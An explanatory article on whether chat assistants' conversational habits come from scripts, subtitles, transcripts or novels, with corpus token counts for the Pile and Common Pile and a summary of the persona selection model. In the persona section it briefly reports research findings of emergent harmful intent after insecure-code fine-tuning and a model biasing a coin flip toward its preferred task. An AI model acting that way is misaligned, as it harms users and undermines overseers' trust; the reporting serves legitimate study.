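# Screenplays, subtitles and dialogue transcripts as sources of chat assistants' personas

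## What the claim says: scripted dialogue and the chat format

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers build the assistant in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to make these predictions from a very large corpus of web pages, books, code, forum threads and other text. The pretraining mixture is the set of sources and the share each one gets. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a love letter from the first few lines but has no settled manner of its own. The second phase, post-training, uses example conversations and feedback on answers to turn the base model into an assistant.

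To predict text well, a model has to capture how particular people talk, because an angry landlord's letter continues differently from a grateful tenant's. Researchers call a character that a model can produce in text, with its traits and manner of speaking, a persona. The Assistant is the persona whose turns the model writes when a user talks to it. A turn is everything one speaker says before another begins.

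The claim is that the Assistant's conversational habits come more from script-like text than from prose fiction. Pretraining corpora contain a good deal of text that is almost all talk, such as screenplays, film and television subtitles, and transcripts of interviews and hearings. They also contain novels and short stories, where narration surrounds the talk and reports actions, manner and thoughts. No published experiment appears to settle whether the claim is true, though it is appealing because a chat looks so much like a page of script.

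### One exchange in four forms

Suppose that a woman called Ruth takes a broken radio to a repairer called Daniel. A screenplay, the written script of a film or episode, might set out their exchange like this:

```
INT. REPAIR SHOP - DAY

Ruth puts a radio on the counter.

            RUTH
      Can you fix it?

            DANIEL
      (not looking up)
      Probably. When did it stop?

            RUTH
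      Last night. There was a pop.
```

The subtitle file for the finished film holds timed lines of the words spoken on screen:

```
41
00:12:04,100 --> 00:12:05,300
Can you fix it?

42
00:12:06,000 --> 00:12:06,800
Probably.

43
00:12:07,400 --> 00:12:08,600
When did it stop?

44
00:12:09,100 --> 00:12:11,000
Last night. There was a pop.
```

Had Ruth and Daniel been real people, and had an oral historian recorded an interview in the shop, the transcript might contain this passage:

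```
RUTH ADLER: Can you fix it?
DANIEL COLE: Probably. When did it stop?
RUTH ADLER: Last night. There was a [pause] a pop.
```

And a novelist might write:

> "Can you fix it?" Ruth asked. She had already decided he would say no.
>
> Daniel went on wiping his hands. "Probably. When did it stop?"
>
> "Last night. There was a pop."

The words hardly change. What changes is the information around them.

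| Form | Who speaks | Where a turn ends | Manner | Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | A name before each turn | At the next name or line of action | An occasional direction in brackets | Rare; the actor supplies them |
| Subtitles | Usually no indication | No mark; breaks follow screen time | Only what the words carry | Only what the words carry |
| Transcript | A name before each turn | At the next name | An occasional note of a pause or laughter | Only what the speaker tells |
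| Novel | A tag such as "Ruth asked", or inference | At a closing quotation mark, though narration can interrupt a turn | As much as the novelist likes | As much as the novelist likes |

Daniel's single turn is split across two subtitle blocks, and neither is labeled with his name. Most subtitle text has no speaker labels. A model that learns from film dialogue laid out as names and lines is learning from screenplays, which are a different body of text.

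The novel also leaves something out, since its last line has no speaker tag. A reader attributes the line to Ruth because Daniel has just spoken. Prose fiction does contain turn-taking, but a model has to infer it from quotation marks, paragraph breaks and an occasional "she asked". However, only the novel includes Ruth's expectation of a refusal.

### How far a chat resembles a script

A chat is structured like a screenplay or a transcript. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from a company that hosts open models, describes a chat as a list of messages, each with a role that identifies the speaker and content that records what they say. The end of each turn is marked, and there is no narration. A developer can open the chat with a system message about how the model should act. In the guide's example, the message describes a chatbot that always answers in the style of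 a pirate, which is roughly equivalent to a character note in a script.

Chat differs from scripted dialogue most plainly in the length of its turns. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) compares 15,881 conversations between people and chatbots with 10,784 conversations between two people on open topics. The chatbots average 1,008 words a turn, compared with 63 for the person responding in the human conversations. The paper attributes the gap to the unequal roles in chatbot conversations, where a user initiates and an assistant responds, whereas the human pairs talked as equals. Neither collection contains film scripts, so the figures don't directly compare chatbots with screen dialogue. Still, Daniel's turn is five words long, and a thousand-word answer looks more like an article than a character's line.

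### The dialogue that base models continued

The likeness is also partly historical, because developers made early assistants by giving a base model a written dialogue to continue. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of fourteen fictional conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They added a real user's question after the last conversation, followed by the label for the Assistant's turn. The most likely continuation of such a document is another helpful answer, so the base model, which the researchers had not yet altered, wrote one.

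jareddk posted the text of the prompt publicly on GitHub as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens with a short description of an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". Dialogues follow, with turns labeled "Human" and "Assistant". In the first, the human asks whether salt matters when making spaghetti, and the Assistant asks whether this means salt in the water. In another, the human worries about a friend's parenting, and the Assistant repeatedly restates the worry ("It sounds like you're unhappy with the behavior…") before asking the next question. The Assistant also recites a poem that it attributes to Yeats, then admits that it may have remembered it wrongly.

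This document is a script in a quite literal sense: someone composed both parts. It is also awkward for the claim about film and television. Clarifying questions, restatement and confessions of doubt are just the habits that a person might put down to screen dialogue or to recorded interviews, and here developers wrote them in by hand. Askell and colleagues went on to make the effect permanent by a method they call context distillation. If C is the prompt and X is whatever text follows it, the method trains a model so that its probabilities for X without the prompt approach the original model's probabilities for X given C:

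p_new(X) ≈ p_old(X | C)

After that, the model behaves as if the fourteen conversations came before every chat, although users never see them. The paper also notes that without the prompt, its models would be unlikely to keep to the dialogue format. So whatever those models had learned from scripts in pretraining, they did not hold orderly conversations with users by default and needed a cue to do so.

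A base model in this arrangement also does not stop when the Assistant has finished, because nothing in pretraining limits it to one speaker's lines. The most likely next item in the document is the label "Human" and another question, so the model writes those too, just as a screenwriter writes both sides of a conversation. Askell and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the text off whenever the model produced the "Human" label.

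### From typed names to chat templates

When typed names mark the turns in a chat, a user can forge a turn by typing a name. Many developers have replaced typed names with a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show a model where the user's and the Assistant's turns begin and end. According to the newsletter essay *Chat Templates*, OpenAI released documentation for its template, ChatML, in March 2023, and hundreds of public templates have appeared since. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, which uses ChatML with one of OpenAI's models, each message has an opening marker and a role name before it and a closing marker after it. The program uses the closing marker as the signal to stop the model, as programs used the "Human" label in 2021.

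Hugging Face points out that a chat is still one long sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If a program leaves out the marker for the start of the Assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. In a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2024) notes that language models can continue any input, but that it has fine-tuned its own models on inputs of a particular kind. Typed names are also still in use. *HobbyLM* (2026) describes a family of small models, built on a hobbyist's budget, whose smaller chat models use the plain words SYSTEM, USER and ASSISTANT.

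Chat templates make it harder to infer an assistant's sources from the layout of its chats. Screenplays don't use ChatML markers, and developers choose different markers from one another. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records that the marker sequences for the same role differ entirely between model families. A model therefore has to learn that a given marker means "the Assistant speaks now", usually in post-training, though it can happen earlier. The developers of PLaMo 2 put their separator marker into the pretraining data, including question-and-answer data, and the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) credits this with giving the model some chat ability before post-training. A base model that is good at conversation may therefore have learned this from pretraining text that its developers formatted as conversation, rather than from films.

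In post-training, developers also choose which speaker's messages the model learns to write. *Nile-Chat* (2025), on models for Egyptian Arabic, describes a common format in which user and assistant messages alternate, and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, covers only the assistant's messages. Fine-tuning of this kind doesn't train the model to write the user's messages. If the model can write them convincingly, it learned most of that ability earlier, and pretraining text full of dialogue is a plausible source.

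### The persona selection model

The most developed account of how pretraining text could shape the Assistant is *The Persona Selection Model*, published in February by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They claim that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. They also claim that post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, and that users mainly interact with this one. They credit several earlier writers with the idea.

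In its formal version, the persona selection model treats post-training as evidence. Pretraining leaves behind a spread of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, perhaps, or rude, or manipulative. A training example consists of an input x and an answer y. It raises the weight of each hypothesis under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and lowers the weight of the others. Written as Bayes' rule, with h for a hypothesis, this is

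P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) · P(y | x, h)

Take an invented case with only two hypotheses, a patient Assistant and a brusque one, equally likely at the start. The patient one would ask a clarifying question 40% of the time and the brusque one 10%. One training answer that contains such a question moves the patient Assistant from 50% to 80%. Other things that patient characters tend to do in the pretraining text now become likelier as well, although nobody trained for them. If scripts or novels leave a mark on assistants, this is a natural place for it to happen, because the starting weights and the habits that go with each character both come from pretraining. (The arithmetic is an idealisation. Marks and colleagues themselves think that a strict reading of fine-tuning as this kind of updating is somewhat too strong.)

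They offer three kinds of evidence, the most striking of which concerns generalisation. A model trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds may answer unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. These results are easier to explain if training changes the model's estimate of who is speaking than if it teaches isolated behaviours.

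The second kind is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and described the blazer and tie it was wearing. It is hard to see why a developer would train for that, but a model might easily pick it up from human characters. Still, this is the weakest of the three kinds, because human-like behaviour supports the theory while strange behaviour seldom counts against it. When an assistant does something no person would, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to portray a human-like character but lacks the ability. They may well be right, though they concede that such cases are often difficult to judge.

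The third kind of evidence comes from inside models. The internal features that represent traits such as sycophancy or sarcasm in pretraining text also produce those traits in the Assistant when researchers strengthen them. In GPT-4o, a feature that controls broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. An outside paper, *Whether, Not Which* (2026), reports that classifiers can detect emotion in the internal activations of both base models and their post-trained versions, and presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The finding supports the idea that post-training reuses representations learned in pretraining, but it has no bearing on which pretraining text produced them.

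Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. The possibilities they describe range from an underlying model that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral simulator in which all the aims belong to the character. One of their experiments fits neither extreme well. They wrote a user's message announcing a coin flip, with a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes on heads and a harmful one on tails, and cut it off just before the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically split about evenly. Post-training had somehow tilted the user's words in the Assistant's favour, which one would not expect of a neutral simulator. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that assistants may come to resemble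 the personas of pretraining less as post-training grows longer and more intensive. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on stories with only human characters changed the Assistant, a result that may conflict with the theory, according to the paper.

The claim about scripts depends on which format of text matters, but the theory does not cover this. Marks and colleagues list the kinds of entity that can become personas, but they do not rank the kinds of document in which those entities appear. Their worked example of persona modelling is a paragraph of narrative about two former colleagues, with no dialogue. They cite the Terminator and HAL 9000, both film characters, as bad role models. But training corpora include film characters in plot summaries, reviews, fan forums and novelisations as well as in screenplays and subtitles, so finding the Terminator in an assistant would not show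 that the model had learned him from a script.

When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a programmer's notebook file instead of writing a poem. When they sent Claude Opus 4.5 only a prompt placeholder in curly brackets, it replied with many lines of Python. They explain this by noting that "Human" and "Assistant" labels occur in code that calls Anthropic's service. The training text that most resembles Anthropic's chat layout may therefore be code. This possibility weakens any argument that assistants' personas come from screenplays in particular because a chat looks like one.

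### Three claims in one

"Assistants get their conversation from scripts" can refer to at least three things: how assistants take turns, what role they play, and what tone they use. The claim can be true of any one of these and false of the others. For example, a model might learn turn-taking from transcripts, the role of expert from advice forums, and warmth from sample answers that a company paid people to write.

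Claim (a) is about turn-taking, which means speaking, stopping, and fitting the next turn to what the other party said. In the script version, labelled text teaches this because the labels show where one speaker gives way to another. Unlabelled subtitles would teach it less well, because the remarks answer each other but nothing marks the change of speaker. The prose-fiction alternative is that models learn turn-taking from quoted dialogue, where answers also tend to follow questions, and that the chat template adds only the layout. The need for a long prompt in 2021 is weak evidence against any strong form of (a), in either version.

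Claim (b) concerns the roles of the two parties, one of whom wants something that the other is there to provide. Screenplays have such pairs in their doctors and patients, and their lawyers and clients. Interview transcripts fit less well than they first appear to, because the questioner leads and the guest answers at length, so the Assistant would have to be the guest. Prose fiction also has tutors, servants and physicians, and its narration can explain what they owe to the people they serve, which a screenplay mostly leaves to the actor. Role labels do affect models after post-training. *The Self-Correction Illusion* changed only the role label around a passage of text and found that the label affected whether models openly flagged an error. But post-training could have produced that sensitivity without scripts or novels.

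Claim (c) is about character and voice, meaning word choice, warmth, humour and the way of expressing doubt. It is supported by the fact that a character in a script, like the Assistant, exists on the page almost entirely as speech. On the prose alternative, novels are better training for a consistent character because they also give the reasons behind the speech, so the model can connect what people say with what they think and want. The two versions could both be partly right, with the phrasing coming from scripts and the dispositions from novels. Neither explains the Assistant's long answers very well. A thousand words on why the radio popped would sound odd from Daniel in any of his four forms, and textbooks and reference articles are at least as likely a source for the voice of such an answer.

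## Counting scripts, subtitles and transcripts in a training corpus

To judge whether assistants got their manners from scripts, it helps to know how much script-like text the underlying models were trained on. Counting it requires a pretraining mixture with a published composition. A good starting point is the Pile, a corpus of mostly English text that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, released in 2020. It is old by the field's standards, but it is unusually well documented, and several companies have trained models on it.

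### The Pile's subtitles and books

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a training corpus with 22 parts, two of which consist of subtitles. One of these, OpenSubtitles, contains English subtitles for films and television. The team took the text, without metadata, from a collection that Jörg Tiedemann had described in 2016 as a resource for translation research. They hoped it would provide natural dialogue and expose models to fiction other than prose, which might help with screenwriting. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022), in *Datasheet for the Pile*, count 446,612 files in OpenSubtitles and state that they do not know how old the contents are.

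To build YouTube Subtitles, the team asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, for search terms, filtered its suggestions by hand, and repeated this until the list was long enough. They gathered about 1,000 videos for each term and downloaded their human-written captions in every available language, ending up with 173,651 videos. The search terms leaned towards educational topics, so much of the text is probably one person explaining something rather than conversation. This makes it closer to an assistant's long answer than most film dialogue is.

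The Pile has no collection of screenplays.

Three parts of the Pile are collections of books. Books3 has 196,640 fiction and nonfiction books copied from a private file-sharing site. The Gutenberg part has 28,602 books from before 1919, and BookCorpus2 has 17,868 from Smashwords, a site for self-published authors. The table lists these with the subtitles and the Pile's other sources of talk.

| Part | Size (GiB) | Passes | Weight | Tokens in a run of 300 billion |
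|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | 12.98 | 1.5 | 1.55% | 4.4 billion |
| YouTube Subtitles | 3.73 | 2.0 | 0.60% | 2.7 billion |
| EuroParl (European Parliament proceedings) | 4.59 | 2.0 | 0.73% | 2.9 billion |
| Ubuntu IRC (technical chat rooms) | 5.52 | 2.0 | 0.88% | 3.3 billion |
| Hacker News (comment threads) | 3.90 | 2.0 | 0.62% | 1.7 billion |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 32.20 | 2.0 | 5.13% | 18.0 billion |
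| Books3 | 100.96 | 1.5 | 12.07% | 30.6 billion |
| Gutenberg | 10.88 | 2.5 | 2.17% | 5.9 billion |
| BookCorpus2 | 6.30 | 1.5 | 0.75% | 1.9 billion |

Sizes are in gibibytes (about 1.07 billion bytes each) and don't include repetition. Gao and colleagues repeated the parts of the Pile they most wanted a model to learn from. Passes are the number of times each part appears in one complete reading of the Pile. Weight is a part's share of all bytes after that repetition.

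The last column is a calculation from their figures. A share of bytes isn't quite a share of tokens, because the program that cuts text into tokens cuts some kinds of text more finely than others. So for a run of N tokens, with w for a part's weight, r for its tokens per byte and R for the Pile's average of 0.2934,

tokens from the part = N × w × (r / R)

For OpenSubtitles this gives 300 billion × 0.0155 × (0.2765 / 0.2934), or about 4.4 billion.

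The two subtitle parts together contain 7.1 billion tokens and the books contain 38.4 billion, more than five times as many. If only film and television subtitles count, the ratio is nearly nine to one. The YouTube figure overstates the amount of distinct text, because some of its tokens are the same captions in other languages. Adding European Parliament transcripts brings the script-like total to 10 billion, but Biderman and colleagues note that much of EuroParl is one text repeated in different languages.

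Including chat rooms, comment threads and Stack Exchange raises the total to 33 billion, not far short of the total for books, but it is then no longer a count of scripts. A question and answer on Stack Exchange have two speakers and two turns, but so do a letter and its reply, and neither pair is a script.

On these figures, models have not read more scripts than novels, so the claim can't rest on that argument. If each token had the same influence on the Assistant's manner, prose would have much more influence than scripts. But that assumption is implausible, because it would also make assistants talk like biomedical papers. The PubMed Central archive has 14.40% of the Pile's weight, more than Books3.

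The 38.4 billion book tokens are not all prose fiction. Gao and colleagues print two random samples from Books3, one about the philosopher Alain Badiou and the other about Japan's burakumin minority. Both look like nonfiction, though two samples are too few to estimate the share of nonfiction. Novels also contain a lot of dialogue. Suppose that half of the book tokens are fiction and that a third of the fiction is quoted speech. Both figures are guesses, but they would give 6.4 billion tokens of dialogue in novels, close to the 7.1 billion in subtitles, and 12.8 billion tokens of narration. Training on the Pile may therefore expose a model to about as much fictional dialogue from books as dialogue of any kind from subtitles.

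Gao and colleagues considered adding fan fiction to the Pile, which would have increased its share of prose. They estimate that hundreds of gibibytes of fan fiction exist online, but they left it out because other data were easier to get. They also left out the US Congressional Record, a large body of political speech, after finding a great deal of extremely racist material in it.

### Films and episodes in commercial models

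In *There's No Longer Any Doubt That Hollywood Writing Is Powering AI*, an article for The Atlantic, the journalist Alex Reisner (2024) examined which films are in the OpenSubtitles data and who has trained on it, which a corpus's list of parts doesn't reveal. He found dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. The collection has all of The Wire, over 600 episodes of The Simpsons, and the complete list of Best Picture nominees between 1950 and 2016. The data also includes scripted "live" remarks from Academy Awards broadcasts. He names Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce and Bloomberg among the companies that have used it.

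He had seen the data set mentioned in papers about the development of language models, so he downloaded it and examined its contents. The evidence that developers used it therefore comes from their own papers, which are about the best source available without access to a company's servers. These papers do not show that any company's current assistant was trained on these files.

An appendix to Anthropic's 2021 paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* lists "movie scripts" among some smaller parts of the training data, most of them from the Pile. But the Pile has subtitles and no screenplays, and Biderman and colleagues name the paper among those that used OpenSubtitles. The "movie scripts" were almost certainly subtitles, so this source probably didn't give the models the pages of character names and stage directions found in screenplays.

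The same appendix permits a rough count. Anthropic's natural-language data came to about 400 billion tokens, of which 220 billion were filtered web pages and 128 billion were internet books. That leaves some 52 billion for everything else, including Wikipedia, legal documents, patents and the film dialogue. Anthropic did not repeat any data, and a single reading of OpenSubtitles is about 3.9 billion tokens at the Pile's rate. On that reckoning books outweighed film subtitles by roughly 33 to one. (Anthropic used a different tokenizer from the one behind the Pile's figures, so the ratio is approximate. It also removed near-duplicates, which would push the ratio up.)

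Reisner explains that the files "are not scripts, exactly." They are subtitles that users of the OpenSubtitles website typically extract from discs and internet streams with text-recognition software and then upload. The A.V. Club's summary of his work, *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*, makes a comparison in its headline that nothing in the article supports. A large collection of subtitles does not establish that models were trained on fewer screenplays, because training data may also include screenplays from ordinary web pages, which Reisner's figures don't cover.

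Reisner also writes that if a chatbot can imitate a mobster from a crime show, data like these are part of the reason. That seems likely enough when a user asks for a mobster and the model draws on whatever its training data contains about mobsters. But an inventory of films can't show whether such data also shape the Assistant's default manner.

OpenSubtitles also contains documentaries and news programmes. For Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025), Andrew Deck used The Atlantic's search tool and found hundreds of documentary films and more than a thousand episodes of news programmes and documentary series, dating from 1964 to 2018. They include 111 episodes of the BBC's Panorama, 19 of the American series Frontline, and ten specials presented by the interviewer Louis Theroux. Their number is on the order of 1% of the 138,000 titles that Reisner counted.

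That share is small, but it makes the categories harder to separate. Someone who traced an assistant's gentle follow-up questions to OpenSubtitles would still have to determine whether they came from a screenwriter or from Theroux. The data also include David Attenborough's narration for Planet Earth, which is a monologue.

A title's presence in a data set does not prove that a particular company trained on it. The Atlantic's later search tool for YouTube videos came with a caution, reproduced in beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025), that a company may have omitted particular videos when it trained its products. The same applies to films. If the Pile included the subtitles for The Godfather, a company that trained on the whole Pile trained on them, but a company that used a filtered selection may not have.

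The companies behind the most widely used commercial assistants do not currently publish their full pretraining mixtures with the weight of each source. Outsiders don't know whether film subtitles are still included, how often models are trained on them, or what has replaced them. They also don't know how much conversation developers write or generate for pretraining, which could easily exceed all the subtitles in the Pile. Even the relatively open 2021 appendix gave percentages for web pages and books but none for "movie scripts".

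### What newer open mixtures contain

More recent corpora with published contents differ from earlier ones, for legal as much as scientific reasons. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte corpus of text that is in the public domain or that its owners have licensed for free reuse. Studios don't license their dialogue that way, and the corpus doesn't include the OpenSubtitles collection.

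The Common Pile instead has a great deal of recorded speech. Kandpal and colleagues chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and used the speech-recognition program Whisper to transcribe over 1.1 million videos (more than 470,000 hours). They added debates from the UK House of Commons since 1918 and proceedings of the House of Lords since 1999. They also took every plain-text document available from the US government's GovInfo service, presumably including congressional hearings, since GovInfo publishes them. The corpus also includes public chat logs from Ubuntu's channels since 2004.

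At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, the 470,000 hours of transcribed video come to about 4.2 billion words, or some 5.6 billion tokens at four tokens to every three words. The team trained one of its two models, Comma v0.1-1T, on a trillion tokens. If each transcript appeared once in that training, the videos supplied a little over half a percent of the tokens. The true share depends on the filtering and on how heavily the team weighted the transcripts. Each transcript would have to appear about four times to match the 2.4% of tokens that subtitles contribute to a training run on the Pile.

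The books in the Common Pile come largely from collections of old works whose copyright has expired, which in the United States means those published before 1929, along with openly licensed textbooks and academic books. The corpus therefore contains few recent novels and, apart from whatever is in its web pages, hardly any film dialogue. If assistants built from models trained on it converse in much the same way as other assistants, then neither film dialogue nor modern novels are strictly necessary for that behavior, though it could still come from parliamentary debates, YouTube transcripts and Victorian fiction.

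Kandpal and colleagues write that online discussion forums can help models follow conversational structure, because the forums contain questions and answers over several turns. They make no similar remark about parliamentary debates, and they value the videos as "high-quality speech-based textual content". Their claim about forums is a rationale rather than an experimental result, but corpus builders seem to look to forums when they want a model to learn turn-taking.

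Licensing also determines which conversations and transcripts a corpus includes. Kandpal and colleagues excluded Hacker News comment threads and YouTube Commons, a large collection of YouTube transcripts, from the Common Pile because they did not trust the licensing information for either. The Open License Corpus, an earlier and smaller open corpus, does include Hacker News conversations. Another open corpus, KL3M, consists almost entirely of government documents. Common Corpus is about as large as the Common Pile (7.4 terabytes against 7.6) but spreads its text over more languages, so it provides less English training text of every kind.

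A low count of screen dialogue in current open mixtures is poor evidence of a low count in the training data for ChatGPT or Claude, because the open mixtures are a biased sample. Their builders had to worry about publishing them, and copyright holders have already forced takedowns of the Pile. Builders with that worry will leave out film subtitles first, while a developer that keeps its data private has less reason to exclude them.

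### How counts go wrong

Web text is the largest part of most mixtures, and a crawl can contain screenplay archives, fan-made transcripts of television episodes and interviews from magazine sites without anyone having listed them. The size of a named subtitle collection is a poorer guide to the total amount of script-like text when the crawl is larger. Script-like pages would have to make up 8.6% of the Pile's 227 GiB main web crawl to equal the contribution of OpenSubtitles, which seems unlikely. In a mixture with two trillion tokens of web text, however, a share of only 0.25% would come to 5 billion tokens, more than OpenSubtitles contributes to the 300-billion-token run.

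Cleaning can also change a script before it enters the corpus. Gao and colleagues describe a rule from an earlier corpus that deletes every line without closing punctuation, and reject it as too aggressive. In the screenplay of Ruth and Daniel in the repair shop, the rule would remove the scene heading, the names and the direction "(not looking up)". It would leave "Ruth puts a radio on the counter" followed by unattributed remarks. A count of source websites would list the page as a screenplay, but the model would be trained on something more like subtitles.

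OpenSubtitles in the Pile also contains duplicates. It has 446,612 files, whereas Reisner counted about 138,000 films and episodes, so there are more than three files per title. The extra files are probably complete subtitles rather than fragments. *Screen time!* (2014), a blog post introducing a search tool for the same website's subtitles, counts about 87,000 titles and over 600 million words, or roughly 7,000 words per title.

 

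A subtitle file in the Pile averages about 30 KiB, or 5,000 to 6,000 words of English, which is close to the length of a whole film or episode. The most likely explanation is that the Pile holds several uploads of many titles, although Reisner may also have been unable to match some files to a title.

Gao and colleagues removed duplicate documents only within their web pages because they lacked computer memory, so repeated subtitle files would have stayed in. If each title appears about three times, the 3.9 billion tokens in OpenSubtitles contain only about 1.2 billion tokens of distinct dialogue. Popular films presumably attract the most uploads, which would make the screen dialogue a model trains on even less varied. Books are also duplicated to some degree, since a Victorian novel can appear in both Books3 and Gutenberg.

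Searching a crawl for telltale strings misses some scripts, subtitles and transcripts, and also returns other kinds of text. A search for "INT." finds properly formatted screenplays but misses subtitle files. A search for a name followed by a colon finds transcripts, but also recipes, computer code and, in recent crawls, people's pasted conversations with chatbots. Kandpal and colleagues had a similar problem with a simpler target. They searched 52 web crawls for pages with a Creative Commons licence marker and got many false positives, such as pages where the licence covered only a photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand.

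A classifier that reads a page and labels its format (news article, forum thread, transcript, short story) does better than a string search. It has to be a classifier of format, because topic won't do: Gao and colleagues sorted the Pile's documents by topic, and a sorting of that kind might well put a courtroom drama next to real court opinions. But when the thing sought is rare, even a good classifier can be badly off. Let p be the true share of transcripts, s the fraction of transcripts that the classifier catches, and f the fraction of other pages that it wrongly labels as transcripts. The share it reports is

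q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

As an invented but reasonable example, if transcripts make up p = 0.5% of pages, and a classifier correctly labels s = 90% of them but also mislabels f = 1% of other pages as transcripts, the reported share q is about 1.4%, nearly three times the true share. Most of the pages labelled as transcripts would be something else. Researchers can estimate s and f by checking a sample by hand, then correct the reported share with p = (q − f) / (s − f). The same correction applies to a reported share of creative writing, a label that can cover poems and personal essays as well as stories with dialogue. A share of pages also needs converting into a share of tokens, since a transcript of a two-hour hearing is far longer than a typical web page.

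### A share of tokens and a share of influence

Even an exact count would show only what the model was trained on, while the claim is about what it learned. An experiment by Gao and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. They trained identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on three samples of about 40 gigabytes each: one from the Pile, one from unfiltered web pages, and one from CC-100, a filtered web corpus. They then measured how well each model predicted unseen text.

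The measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, where lower is better.

| Text to predict | Trained on the Pile | Trained on unfiltered web pages | Trained on CC-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | 1.09 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Books3 | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.23 |
| BookCorpus2 | 1.06 | 1.09 | 1.13 |

The Pile sample would have contained about 0.6 gigabytes of film subtitles and eight times as much text from Books3 (4.8 gigabytes). Yet the Pile model's improvement over the model trained on unfiltered web pages was twice as large on subtitles (0.12) as on Books3 (0.06). A natural explanation is that a model already learns a good deal about the prose in books from ordinary web pages but much less about film dialogue, so a small amount of added dialogue makes a large difference.

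The comparison with CC-100 comes out the other way, with a gain of 0.09 on subtitles and 0.15 on Books3. Gao and colleagues suspect that CC-100's filter, which discards pages too similar to Wikipedia or too different from it, removed much of the corpus's variety. Whatever the reason, the value of a source depends on what else is in the mixture. The experiment also tested only how well models predict subtitles and books, which is very different from how an assistant greets a user.

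Influence may also depend on layout. If a chat with marked turns mainly draws on what the model learned from documents with marked turns, those documents matter most and are the ones to count. In the Pile, OpenSubtitles would add almost nothing to that count, because subtitles seldom name the speaker. EuroParl keeps the politicians' names and Hacker News keeps the commenters' names, but the largest source by far is Stack Exchange, with 18 billion of the 300 billion tokens in the training run. Gao and colleagues put "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, and kept only the top three answers that had at least three votes.

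*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes how Anthropic trained its models to behave as if they had been given a long prompt. Half of the text used in this training consisted of Stack Exchange questions, and the researchers placed the label "Assistant:" before the answers. For those models, well-liked answers from strangers on a forum were therefore examples of the Assistant speaking.

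## Finding out who is speaking in subtitle text

Film viewers can usually tell who is speaking from the picture and the voices, but a model trained on the subtitles has only the words. What it can learn about conversation depends on how much of the back-and-forth between speakers the text preserves.

### What an OpenSubtitles file holds

Most files on the OpenSubtitles website look like the one for Ruth and Daniel's scene, with numbered and timed blocks. Lison and Tiedemann, in *OpenSubtitles2016*, give the usual limits as two lines per block, 40 to 50 characters per line, and one to six seconds on screen. Subtitlers therefore divide the text to suit reading speed rather than grammar. In a German example they print, one sentence about cutting sugar cane runs across two blocks, and the next block holds three sentences.

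Ordinary subtitle files don't mark changes of speaker or scene, except that some subtitlers put a dash before a line when a second person speaks within the same block. Subtitles for deaf viewers also describe sounds, such as a door slamming, and may name a speaker who is out of sight.

Lison and Tiedemann prepared the files for translation research by joining the blocks back into sentences. Their program used punctuation and the time between blocks to determine whether a new block continued the previous sentence. It also corrected about nine million words in eleven languages, often where text-recognition software had confused "I" with "l". Each output file lists the sentences with their times, plus details such as the film's genre and year. It doesn't identify speakers, though Lison and Tiedemann hoped to add information from film transcripts later.

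Lison and Doğruöz, in *Detecting Machine-translated Subtitles in Large Parallel Corpora*, report that online translation engines produced a substantial number of the uploaded subtitles. The wording in the English file for a foreign film may therefore come from machine translation rather than a screenwriter.

### What is left in the Pile

The Pile's builders took the sentences and dropped the rest, including the times. Gao and colleagues print two random samples of the result, in which each sentence has its own quotation marks:

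> "Got what?" "Our sub." "Did he say sub?" "Mm-hmm."

This looks like dialogue from a novel with the narration removed, which is misleading. In a novel, two quotations in a row with nothing between them usually come from two people. Here a closing quotation mark shows only that a sentence has ended. Ruth and Daniel's exchange about the radio would come out like this:

> "Can you fix it?" "Probably." "When did it stop?" "Last night." "There was a pop."

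There are five quotations but only three turns.

Subtitle text also leaves out scene changes. In the same sample, some characters plan to drive through the night, and one asks, "Anybody have trouble sleeping in a car?" The next words are "whoa" and "Wait a minute", followed by a complaint about missing offices. The film has probably cut to their arrival, but the text doesn't mark the cut.

Subtitles do keep the lines in order. Biderman and colleagues describe each document as the subtitles for one film, so all of a character's lines are at least in the same document. However, an average file is about 8,700 tokens long, and GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. A model of that generation would have processed a film in four or five pieces. This is less of an obstacle for current models, which can process much longer texts at once.

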